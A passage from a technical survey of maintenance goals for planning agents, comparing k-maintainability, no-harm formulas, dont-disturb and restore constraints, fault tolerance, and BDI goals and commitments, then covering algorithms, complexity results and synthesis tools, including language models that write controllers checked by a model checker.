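| Cleans a dirty room, dirties a clean one | no | yes |
| Waits in a dirty room, dirties a clean one | no | no |

For k = 1, the two demands together simplify to □○(f ∨ interfered), so f must hold after every step the agent takes. This is Nakamura and colleagues' □₁, so their operator excludes the muddy cleaner at k = 1 but, as with the lamp, not at k = 2 or above.

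Adding the no-harm formula never makes a k-maintainable goal unachievable. Any policy that k-maintains f can be changed so that the agent waits whenever f holds. This adds no states to the closure, the set of states that can arise. When f is false, the agent acts as before, so it recovers just as fast, and it no longer makes f false.

The algorithm that Baral and colleagues published in 2008 returns policies of this kind. It assigns actions only in states where f is false, so the agent does nothing once f is true. The gap in the definition therefore doesn't affect the policies the algorithm constructs, but it matters when someone writes a policy by other means and uses the definition only to check it.

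Doing nothing while f holds can waste time, though. In the two-buffer system, the policy Kb keeps processing objects in buffer 2 while buffer 1 is empty, which never makes f false. An agent that waits instead may leave buffer 2 full. If three insertions then arrive together, this agent is in ⟨3,3⟩ and needs six steps to empty buffer 1. Under Kb, if both buffers are empty beforehand, the same burst leads to ⟨3,0⟩, where three steps are enough. The no-harm formula allows both policies, so it is a better requirement than a ban on acting while f holds.

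The formula covers only immediate harm. If the cleaner leaves a tap running and the sink overflows two steps later, the overflow may count as an environment action in the model, so the formula remains true. The formula also doesn't restrict what the agent does once f is false. An agent that moves an object from buffer 2 back to an already occupied buffer 1 makes matters worse without violating the formula.

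### Keeping the condition true throughout

Singh's fixpoint definition requires every action to preserve the agent's ability to keep the condition true. This covers the case of the running tap, because a cleaner who leaves it on may no longer be able to keep the floor dry.

Singh adds that "one cannot maintain that which is false". If a room is dirty, the agent must first achieve a clean room and then maintain it. Singh's logic can express this as the single goal of reaching a state in which the agent can maintain a clean room. Baral and colleagues start from the opposite intuition, that maintenance is needed because things go out of shape. In Singh's terms, their diligent cleaner repeatedly achieves a clean room.

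Baral and colleagues describe two other strict notions. Charles Ortiz's maintenance actions require a formula to be true throughout. Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne define a maintenance task by a set of bad states the agent must never enter, and an achievement task by a set of states, at least one of which it must reach. Designers can combine the two kinds of task in one formula.

Baral and colleagues find that their own problem, with no fixed limit on k, corresponds to Wooldridge and Dunne's achievement tasks, not their maintenance tasks, when neither the agent's choices nor the effects of its actions depend on the history. The difference matters because a customer who asks for "maintenance" could get either a guarantee that f never fails or a promise to restore it.

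The strict view is right for damage that nobody can undo. Under k-maintainability, the agent must also prevent such damage, because it must prevent any break that it could not repair within k undisturbed steps, as in the earlier example of the road past the ditch.

k-maintainability does not require the agent to prevent a break that it can repair in time, even when prevention would be easy. A gardener who could keep a lawn green by turning on a sprinkler is allowed to let it go brown every week and then revive it.

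A more precise demand for prevention is that the agent's policy must guarantee that f stays true from now on wherever some policy could. If nobody else enters the room, this rules out the cleaner in muddy boots, because waiting would keep the room clean. If users can dirty the room at any moment, no policy can guarantee that it stays clean, so the demand rules out nothing and the cleaner may dirty the room too. A specification for a shared room therefore needs the no-harm formula even if it already includes prevention.

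### Not disturbing and restoring

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) looked for a way to stop agents from doing damage while carrying out orders. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files.

They assume that the agent knows the whole initial state, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nobody else changes anything. This rules out interference, so the only question is what the agent itself may do. They propose two constraints on a sequence of n actions. W₀ describes the world when the agent receives its order, Wⱼ the world after action j, and G the goal in the order. C is a condition, and Cθ is one instance of it, such as the condition for a particular file.

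- dont-disturb(C): if Cθ is true in W₀, it is true in every Wⱼ.
- restore(C): if Cθ is true in W₀, it is true in Wₙ, unless G requires it to be false.

Dont-disturb applies after every action, while restore applies only at the end. An order can override restore but not dont-disturb. The software agent must therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting protected files, but it obeys an order even if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed.

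Both constraints apply to each instance separately. If one of a user's private files is already readable by everyone, the agent need not protect that file, but it must not expose another. This helps prevent the agent from making matters worse once f is false. For example, a designer could apply dont-disturb to each free place in buffer 1 instead of to the condition that the whole buffer is empty. The agent would then not be allowed to put objects into places that were free at the start.

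Because dont-disturb compares later states with W₀, it does not protect a clean room if the room was dirty when the cleaner received the order. The cleaner may clean it and dirty it again any number of times. Weld and Etzioni also describe the constraint informally as requiring that no action make C false, which would exclude this behavior. The no-harm formula excludes it too, because it compares each state with the one just before.

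A planner can enforce dont-disturb as it builds a plan. Before adding an action, it checks whether any effect of the action could violate a constraint. If the effect was already true at the start, the action is harmless. If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can ensure the condition is false. It can also change the situation so that the effect does no damage, for instance by copying a file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise it must leave the action out and look for another way. For restore, the planner first finds a plan for the order and then adds steps to clean up. It abandons any cleanup goal it cannot achieve.

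Restore matters because many useful jobs break a condition for a while. To search old mail, the software agent has to uncompress files, and it compresses them again afterwards. Both dont-disturb and the no-harm formula are too strict here because they would forbid this. The cleaner in muddy boots is a problem because breaking f serves no other purpose. A designer might therefore use restore for conditions that are easy to re-establish and dont-disturb for the rest.

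Neither constraint requires an agent to repair damage caused by others. Policy B, which always waits, satisfies both. k-maintainability imposes almost the opposite duties, since the agent must repair damage no matter who caused it but may cause repairable damage itself.

Weld and Etzioni consider adding a parameter to their constraints to specify whose actions count, such as "self", a named person, or "everyone". With "everyone", the agent would clean up after others and try to prevent their violations. They expect several problems. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it may tidy up while someone is still working. Users would probably find an agent that guards them against their own mistakes extremely annoying. An agent that cannot see everything might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

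The first problem also affects k-maintainability. A policy that 1-maintains a clean room must clean it at the first opportunity, even if the person using the room has only paused. The model cannot represent that someone has not finished.

### Closure and convergence

Research on fault tolerance combines repair with doing no harm. Dijkstra's self-stabilizing networks reach a legitimate state from any starting state. In the summary by Baral and colleagues, Dijkstra also requires every move from a legitimate state to lead to another legitimate state. The cleaner in muddy boots violates this requirement. Baral and colleagues consider self-stabilization essentially the same as maintainability for some finite k, but their definition of maintainability has no counterpart to the second requirement.

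Two of Dijkstra's other conditions prevent a network from meeting the requirement by stopping. In every legitimate state, at least one machine must be able to move, and some sequence of moves must lead from any legitimate state to any other. The network therefore continues its ordinary work in legitimate states, much as Kb goes on processing objects while buffer 1 is empty.

Dijkstra's definition does not mention faults, because it already covers every state that a fault could leave behind. Arora and Gouda include faults through a wider set of states, T, that neither the program nor the faults can leave, and they separate the two demands. They call a set of states closed if no step of the program leads out of it. (In k-maintainability, "closure" instead means the set of all states that can arise.) T converges to the set S of legitimate states only if both sets are closed and every run of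 the program from T reaches S.

In the clean room, S contains only "clean", T contains both states, and the faults are the users' actions. Under policy A, S is closed and T converges to it. Under policy B, S is closed, but T does not converge to it because a dirty room stays dirty. A cleaner with muddy boots always returns to S, but S is not closed, so T does not count as converging to it. Only faults may lead out of S, so an agent's repairs do not count as convergence if the agent causes the damage itself.

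This definition is the most satisfactory for an agent with a single condition to maintain. It rules out idle agents and agents that make work for themselves, and the extra demand never makes the goal harder to achieve. It sets no time limit, but a designer can add one with the k of k-maintainability.

### Reactive and proactive goals in agent programs

Programmers often build agents from beliefs, goals and plans, an approach usually called BDI (belief, desire and intention). *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of maintenance goal. An agent with a reactive goal restores a condition after it has failed, while an agent with a proactive goal anticipates the failure and avoids it. The Mars robot that refuels once its fuel is below a threshold has a reactive goal. With a proactive goal, it would refuel earlier.

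According to *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, almost all BDI platforms, including JACK, Jason and Jadex, support only reactive goals. The paper's logic expresses what a group of agents can bring about if some of them act on given plans and goals. Each plan consists of a condition for applying it, an action, and a goal. An agent may take an action only if it belongs to an applicable plan for a current goal, and if there is no such plan, the agent does nothing. In the basic version, a goal disappears permanently once the agent achieves it, but in the version for reactive maintenance, it reappears whenever the maintained condition fails.

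Suppose a cleaner has one goal, a clean room, and one plan, to clean when the room is dirty. The logic then allows only policy A, because the plan applies in a dirty room and the cleaner has no current goal to act on in a clean one. This rules out both leaving a dirty room dirty and dirtying a clean one, without a separate no-harm rule.

A second goal can remove that protection. If the cleaner must also keep some plants watered, and watering them drips on the floor, the cleaner waters them whenever they are dry and then cleans the floor. The logic does not specify whether this is acceptable. Dont-disturb would forbid it, while restore would allow it as long as the floor was clean at the end.

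Dastani and colleagues rely on prevention. Their basic maintenance goal M(φ, τ) requires φ to stay true until τ becomes true. They assume that φ never fails once the agent has adopted the goal, so they include no mechanism for repair. They consider this assumption realistic because other researchers have proposed agents that look ahead and avoid actions that would lead to a violation.

Their main example shows the limits of this assumption. A personal assistant has to book a meeting and make sure that the participants remain available until it takes place. If a key participant drops out, the assistant should negotiate a new time. Their formula for the goal is

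◇(meetingScheduled ∧ (participantsAvailable U meetingOccurs)).

The formula allows a new time, because ◇ requires only that some booking, perhaps a later one, lasts until the meeting. In the program, however, the agent discards this goal once a meeting is scheduled and everyone is available, and keeps only the basic goal that the participants stay available. If someone then falls ill, the assumption is false, and the agent no longer has a goal that would make it look for a new time. The agent cannot prevent an illness by looking ahead at its own actions, so in this example it needs to repair the schedule.

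An agent can combine both kinds of goal. In *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014) describe a life cycle for maintenance goals, based on work by Simon Duff and colleagues. After activation, a maintenance goal enters the Monitoring state, in which the agent watches the condition. If the agent believes the condition is false, it adopts a recovery goal. If it believes the condition is true but will fail unless the agent acts, it adopts a preventive goal. In both cases the maintenance goal becomes Active, then returns to Monitoring when the problem is over. If an attempt fails, the agent tries again.

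An achievement goal ends when its condition becomes true, but a maintenance goal lasts until a separate success or failure condition holds or the agent drops it. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, treat both kinds of goal together, on the grounds that an agent in an unpredictable environment must regularly reconsider which goals to pursue.

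How much the agent prevents depends on its method of prediction, which the designer supplies. A falling fuel level is easy to predict, but users may bring dirt into the clean room at any moment. If the method reports every possible break, the goal is always Active, even though the agent can't stop the users. If it reports only breaks that are certain to happen, the agent never receives a warning. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as foreseeable before "prevent foreseeable breaks" is a complete specification.

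### Commitments that may lapse

One agent often maintains a condition on behalf of another. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2021 conference paper) defines a maintenance commitment as S(x, y, l, m, d), meaning that agent x promises agent y that once l is true, x will sustain m until d becomes true. For example, a gardener might promise a homeowner that, after payment, the lawn will be green and free of bugs until the end of the year.

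Earlier researchers had treated such a promise as a promise to achieve "always m". In *Maintenance commitments*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023) object to this for the same reason that Baral and colleagues object to □f, and they give three new cases. A lawn may turn brown until the gardener treats it. A homeowner may miss a mortgage payment and make it later with a penalty. An aircraft engine may wear out and run again after the manufacturer services it. In each case, the repair is part of what the other side expects.

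Singh is an author of both these papers and the earlier account, which holds that an agent cannot maintain a condition that is false. The two positions are compatible because the earlier account describes what an agent can guarantee, while a commitment describes what it owes someone else. For example, a gardener who cannot guarantee a green lawn can still promise to look after it.

In the 2021 paper's example, an airline promises to pay if a manufacturer commits to keeping an engine running. The manufacturer commits and adopts a maintenance goal to support the commitment, and the airline pays. When the engine stops, the commitment enters a state called Sustain, and the manufacturer adopts a goal to fix the engine. After the repair, the commitment returns to its normal state. In the 2014 version, the manufacturer violates the commitment only if it finally fails to restore the condition or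 cancels after the commitment has taken effect.

It also matters who notices the failure. Under the 2014 rules, the commitment enters Sustain only when the agent responsible for the condition believes the condition has failed or soon will, so a homeowner who sees a brown patch has to tell the gardener. The 2021 paper simplifies this by assuming both sides always agree on the state of the commitment.

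Telang and colleagues prove that no commitment stays in Sustain forever. The proof assumes that all agents act on their goals and that no maintenance goal stays Active indefinitely, which rules out endless interference. The model also leaves out the agents' physical actions, so it cannot show whether a repair will succeed. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about how well a gardener copes with bad weather. k-maintainability is more informative here because it includes a limit on the number of steps and an explicit environment.

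Under the rules for commitments, it also doesn't matter who caused a lapse. A gardener who scorches the lawn with too much fertilizer and then revives it has kept the commitment, just as the cleaner in muddy boots 1-maintains a clean room. A homeowner who wants to exclude this has to add a no-harm condition.

Some damage cannot be repaired. In the 2023 paper, an agent may believe that a dead lawn can never become green again. A gardener can wait until the grass turns brown and still save it, but must act before it dies. A reactive goal is therefore safe only if the agent begins to act while repair is still possible.

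The table shows which demands each notion imposes. In the second column, "others" includes the environment.

| Notion | Never break f itself | Prevent breaks by others | Restore f after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| f true throughout (Singh, Ortiz, Wooldridge and Dunne) | yes | yes | no, because one break is already a failure |
| k-maintainability | no, if it can repair the break in time | only breaks it could not repair in time | yes, within k undisturbed steps |
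| The no-harm formula alone | yes | no | no |
| dont-disturb | yes, for whatever was true at the start | no | no |
| restore | no | no | only its own breaks, by the end of the plan |
| Self-stabilization | yes | no | yes, from any state |
| Arora and Gouda's fault tolerance | yes | only breaks that lead outside the wider set | yes |
| Reactive maintenance goal | no | no | yes |
| Proactive maintenance goal | yes | yes | no |
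| Maintenance commitment | no | if the agent predicts them | yes |

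## What does it cost to compute a maintaining policy?

LTL can express k-maintainability once states record who acted last, but Baral and colleagues give a computational reason for keeping a separate definition. Their algorithm constructs a k-maintaining policy, or establishes that none exists, in time proportional to k times the size of the system. Methods for arbitrary LTL goals had much worse running-time guarantees.

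### Why the shortest route fails

The road map with the ditch is a system of six states:

| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| b | a | c |
| c | a | d |
| d | a | h |
| b | a′ | f |
| f | a | h |
| f | e (environment) | g |

The agent starts in b, so S = {b}. The only desired state is h, so E = {h}. The value of k is 3. The long road goes through c and d, the short road goes through f, and g is the ditch.

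Nakamura and colleagues published an algorithm in 2000 based on taking the first step of a minimum-cost plan. In b, that step is a′, which leads to f, where the environment can push the agent into the ditch. Baral and colleagues describe the algorithm as sound but incomplete, which means that any policy it returns is correct, but it may miss one that exists. Baral and Eiter explain that ordinary search also has trouble here. A program searching forward from b or backward from h has to pick an action before it has determined whether the environment can ruin that choice, so it may have to go back and try another.

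### Counting and discarding

The newer algorithm never has to go back, because it only ever rules states out:

1. For each state, count the fewest agent steps that are certain to reach E if nobody interferes. Discard the state if there is no such number or it exceeds k.
2. Discard every state from which an environment action can lead to a discarded state.
3. Count again using only the remaining states, and repeat until nothing changes.

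If an action has several possible outcomes, its count is one more than the highest count among those outcomes. A policy exists exactly when every starting state survives. In each surviving state outside E, the agent then takes an action with the lowest count.

On the road map, the first count gives b only two steps because it uses the short road. The ditch, g, has no way out, so it is removed first, which causes f to be removed too.

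| State | First count | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 1 |
| f | 1 | discarded |
| g | none | discarded |
| h | 0 | 0 |

The only 3-maintaining policy is therefore to take action a in states b, c and d. With k = 2, the recount would also discard b, and no 2-maintaining policy would exist.

If the ditch had an exit leading to f or h, the algorithm would discard nothing and send the agent down the short road, because it counts only undisturbed steps, like the definition.

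The recount in step 3 is essential. Suppose the map also has two lay-bys, p and q, and from each the agent can drive to the other or to f. Both start with a count of two. Once f is gone, the agent can only drive back and forth between p and q, and the recount discards both.

Baral and colleagues also give a two-phase algorithm for unlimited k, which they say runs in linear time. It counts once, then removes states that the environment can push somewhere bad or that have no action leading to a remaining state. As printed, it gives the wrong answer for the lay-bys. Each has an action leading to the other, so the algorithm removes neither and reports that an agent starting in p can maintain the goal. The full method with k set to the number of states gives the right answer, but its time bound is quadratic.

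### The same computation in Horn clauses

Baral and colleagues found their algorithm by first writing the problem as a set of propositional formulas and looking for truth values that satisfy all of them. This task is called SAT, and no known method solves it quickly for every set of formulas. But when they replaced each proposition with its negation, every formula became a Horn clause, a rule of the form "if all of these are true, so is that". A program can solve Horn clauses in linear time, without guessing any truth values, by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new follows.

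Write no(s, i) for "the agent cannot count on i undisturbed steps from s". For a deterministic system, the rules amount to these:

1. no(s, 0) is true for every s outside E.
2. For s outside E, if no(t, i−1) is true of every state t that the agent can reach from s in one step, so is no(s, i).
3. If an environment action leads from s to t, then no(t, k) implies no(s, k).
4. no(s, i+1) implies no(s, i).
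5. no(s, k) is a contradiction if s is a starting state.

On the road map with k = 3, the derivation is short:

- Rule 1 gives no(b, 0), no(c, 0), no(d, 0), no(f, 0) and no(g, 0).
- The agent has no action in g, so the condition in rule 2 is trivially true there. This gives no(g, 1), no(g, 2) and no(g, 3).
- Rule 3 carries no(g, 3) back to no(f, 3), and rule 4 adds no(f, 2) and no(f, 1).
- Rule 2 gives no(c, 1) from no(d, 0). It also gives no(b, 1) from no(c, 0) and no(f, 0), and then no(b, 2) from no(c, 1) and no(f, 1).

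Nothing else can be derived. Deriving no(b, 3) requires no(c, 2), which requires no(d, 1), which requires no(h, 0), which no rule supplies. Rule 5 never applies, so a policy exists. The states without no(s, 3) are b, c, d and h, the same four that remained after the counting.

If actions can have several outcomes, the encoding also needs statements about state-action pairs. An action fails for i steps if any of its outcomes fails for i − 1, and a state fails for i steps if all its actions do.

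The program derives only what follows from the rules, so the resulting policy covers as many states as any k-maintaining policy can. A designer can see from it where else the agent could safely start, such as c, d or h on the road map. The designer can find the smallest workable k by running the program again with other values.

### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory they need as the input grows. A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as anything in that class. Baral and colleagues classify the question of whether a k-maintaining policy exists:

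| Environment actions | Agent's actions | k | States listed individually | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any, even k = 1 | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| no | uncertain outcomes | part of the input, or unlimited | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| no | deterministic | part of the input, or unlimited | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| no | any | fixed | easier than NL | co-NP-complete |

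When the input lists every state, the Horn encoding puts maintenance in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. P-completeness implies, under widely held assumptions, that parallel processors cannot dramatically speed up the solution.

Without an environment, the agent only has to reach E from each starting state. If its actions are deterministic, this means finding a path in a graph, which is NL-complete and needs very little memory. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the plan must cover every outcome of each successive action, and the problem is P-complete again. A fixed k limits how many successive actions the plan must cover. For k = 1, a program only has to check that each starting state is in E or has an action whose outcomes are all in E. With enough processors, it could do this in constant time.

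When the environment can interfere, a small k no longer makes a policy easier to compute. Reaching E doesn't end the task, because the environment can move the agent out again, and the agent must be able to return from wherever it lands. Even if each return takes one step, there is no fixed limit on the number of states the agent may have to return from, and the action chosen in one of them can affect which others it reaches.

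Baral and colleagues prove P-hardness by reducing logical deduction to maintenance. Suppose we want to know whether a statement q follows from given facts and rules, one of which derives q from u and v. In the state "prove q", the agent chooses a rule and reaches a desired state. The environment can then move it to a state where it must prove u, and from there to one where it must prove v. Both states are in the closure, so the agent's policy must handle both. Each state also includes a countdown that rules out circular proofs. The agent can 1-maintain the goal exactly when q follows.

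In this construction, every action has a single outcome and the environment has only one action. That one action replaces uncertain outcomes, because it forces the agent to prepare for both u and v, and it replaces long plans, because it cuts them into single steps. The environment's interference is therefore enough to make the problem as hard as it is in general.

The last column of the table matters more in practice because designers usually describe states by variables rather than listing them. Thirty on/off variables already describe more than a billion states. Since the description is exponentially shorter than the list, the problem's complexity, measured against the length of the description, generally rises by an exponential. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The exception is the case with a fixed k and no environment, which is in co-NP because a failure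 has a short proof consisting of one bad outcome for each of the agent's possible choices.

### A special algorithm or a general one?

Baral and colleagues compare their algorithm with three general approaches. The first is formula progression, which Barbeau, Kabanza and St-Denis used to construct policies. After each state, their program rewrites the goal as whatever still has to happen. Suppose the goal is □Step[k](φ), where φ means that f holds or the environment has just interfered. If φ is true now, the goal stays the same. If φ is false, the program adds the requirement Step[k−1](φ), then Step[k−2](φ) if φ is false again, and so on. Because the number in brackets counts down from k, the formula can take only about k different forms.

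The published program, however, splits every "or" into separate cases and may attach 2ᵏ formulas to each state. Kabanza helped Baral and colleagues work out that the program could skip the splitting for this goal, which reduces the search space from 2ᵏ to k times the size of the input. The program would still need a better search procedure to benefit from this.

Synthesis for GR(1) takes time cubic in the number of states. Pnueli and Rosner's general algorithm for LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

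If each of the two buffers has room for thirty objects, there are 961 states and 3,660 possible steps. Emptying buffer 1 can take sixty undisturbed steps, so k is 60. Multiplying k by the number of possible steps gives about 220,000, while the cube of the number of states is about 890 million and 2⁶⁰ is more than a billion billion. These figures are worst-case bounds that ignore constant factors, so they do not predict running times.

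The comparison with full LTL makes the special algorithm look better than it should, because an LTL specification describes a system by variables. When states are described that way, k-maintainability is EXP-complete, so the fair comparison is between single exponential time for k-maintainability and double exponential time for LTL.

A general method can also be as fast as the special algorithm if it detects the type of goal it is given. The counter that expresses the goal in GR(1) turns maintenance into a safety game, in which the agent only has to avoid losing positions. Solving it takes time proportional to the game's size, which here is roughly k times that of the original system. The Horn clauses in effect solve this game, since no(s, i) marks s as lost for an agent with i steps left.

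Computing a maintaining policy takes little computation because the goal is a safety condition with a counter, and a designer could get the same efficiency without the special definition. The definition still helps because it makes the counter obvious, while in the LTL formula the counter is hidden in k nested "next" operators.

The counter also makes it possible to use existing planners. Compiling environment actions away made the buffer system grow with the cube of its capacity, but Baral and colleagues sketch a more compact translation. It treats an environment action as another possible outcome of the agent's action and records how many steps the agent has taken since the last interference. An ordinary planner for strong cyclic plans can then compute the policy. The translation multiplies the number of states by k, and they leave open whether one exists that adds no states.

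### The experiments of 2008

Baral and colleagues tested several implementations on the buffers, where the goal is to empty both. Each object in buffer 1 needs two steps, a move and then processing, and each object in buffer 2 needs one. The smallest workable k is therefore twice the capacity plus the number of objects that start in buffer 2.

The table gives times in seconds for cases that have a solution. The first two columns start from ⟨1,1⟩ and the third from ⟨3,5⟩. DLV and Smodels are answer set solvers, programs that compute the models of a set of logical rules. Lparse prepares input for Smodels.

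| Method | Capacity 10, k = 45 | Capacity 20, k = 60 | Capacity 30, k = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT formulas, zChaff | 46 | 1,634 | out of memory |
| Horn clauses written out in full, DLV | 2.3 | 13 | out of memory |
| Direct algorithm in Java | 5.4 | 153 | 1,319 |
| General rules with variables, DLV | 15 | 55 | 53 |
| General rules with variables, Lparse and Smodels | 2.8 | 17 | 56 |

The poor result for SAT is weak evidence against SAT solvers, because at capacity 20 zChaff took only 3.4 of the 1,634 seconds and writing out the formulas took the rest. The direct algorithm has the best theoretical guarantee but did worse than general-purpose solvers, which Baral and colleagues attribute to inefficient data structures. The desktop computer had 512 megabytes of memory, so the memory failures also reflect the hardware of the time.

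In tests of programs based on the two-phase method for unlimited k, DLV needed 24 seconds for buffers with a capacity of 100 (10,201 states). The direct version exceeded the 10,000-second limit at capacity 80. The experiments support using logic programming to get a working program quickly, but systems of this size are tiny by the standards of hardware or robotics.

### Synthesis tools in 2025 and 2026

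Full LTL synthesis has become far more practical than its doubly exponential bound suggests. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a tool that translates a formula into an automaton and solves a game on it. The automaton can be doubly exponential in size, but often only a small part of it matters for deciding who wins. SemML therefore builds the automaton piece by piece, using machine learning to guess which pieces to build first, and stops once it can determine the winner. It solves more problems than the established tools Strix and ltlsynt, and is faster. If no controller exists, it can return a winning strategy for the environment. For a maintenance goal, this strategy would show how the environment defeats the agent when k is too small.

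Tools for LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, also solve most of their benchmark problems. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), Cosy solved 3,149 of 3,380 problems, Nike solved 3,000, and LydiaSyft solved 2,835.

Neither set of results concerns agents whose environment may act any number of times in a row. Hofmann and Claßen do allow this, and their running times are much less encouraging. In one test, a robot collects dirty dishes that people leave in various rooms:

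| Rooms | Dishes | Size of the system (nodes) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 2.6 s |
| 1 | 2 | 150 | 155 s |
| 2 | 1 | 109 | 69 s |
| 3 | 1 | 483 | 31 min |
| 2 | 2 | – | over 2 h |

In a warehouse test, computing a policy took 12 seconds with one box and 3.7 hours with two, and exceeded the four-hour limit with three. The systems are small, so most of the time goes into building them. The program calls a theorem prover to reason with incomplete information, such as how many objects a box contains and which of them are fragile. It also explores every order in which the robot could handle identical boxes. The slowness in these examples comes from this construction rather than from an unrestrained environment, and a designer who can list the states in advance avoids most of it.

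The biggest recent change is that language models now write controllers. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tests this on the 1,586 problems of SYNTCOMP 2025, the annual competition for synthesis tools. A reasoning model reads the specification and writes a circuit, or a strategy for the environment if it concludes that no circuit can satisfy the specification. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run, then either proves the answer correct or returns a run that violates the specification. If it returns a violation, the model tries again.

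| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SemML, earlier version | 1,295 |
| ltlsynt, the competition winner | 1,297 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after up to two corrections | 1,467 |

The competition gave the conventional tools an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory per problem. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off solved only 123 problems. The model checker proved every counted solution correct, so nobody has to trust the language model.

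This division of labor suits k-maintainability because checking a policy is much easier than finding one. Given a policy, a program computes the closure and looks for the longest undisturbed run outside E, which takes time proportional to the size of the closure. If the run is too long or loops, the program can send it back as a counterexample.

*Natural Synthesis* also asks models for a single design that works for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. The model checker can test a design only for particular numbers of clients, so passing the tests does not prove that it works for all of them. For the buffers, such a proof is easy to write by hand. The cautious policy clears buffer 2 before each move. With i objects in buffer 1 and j in buffer 2, every step of this policy lowers 2i + j by exactly one. If both buffers start empty, j never exceeds one, so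 2n + 1 undisturbed steps are enough to empty both, whatever their capacity n.
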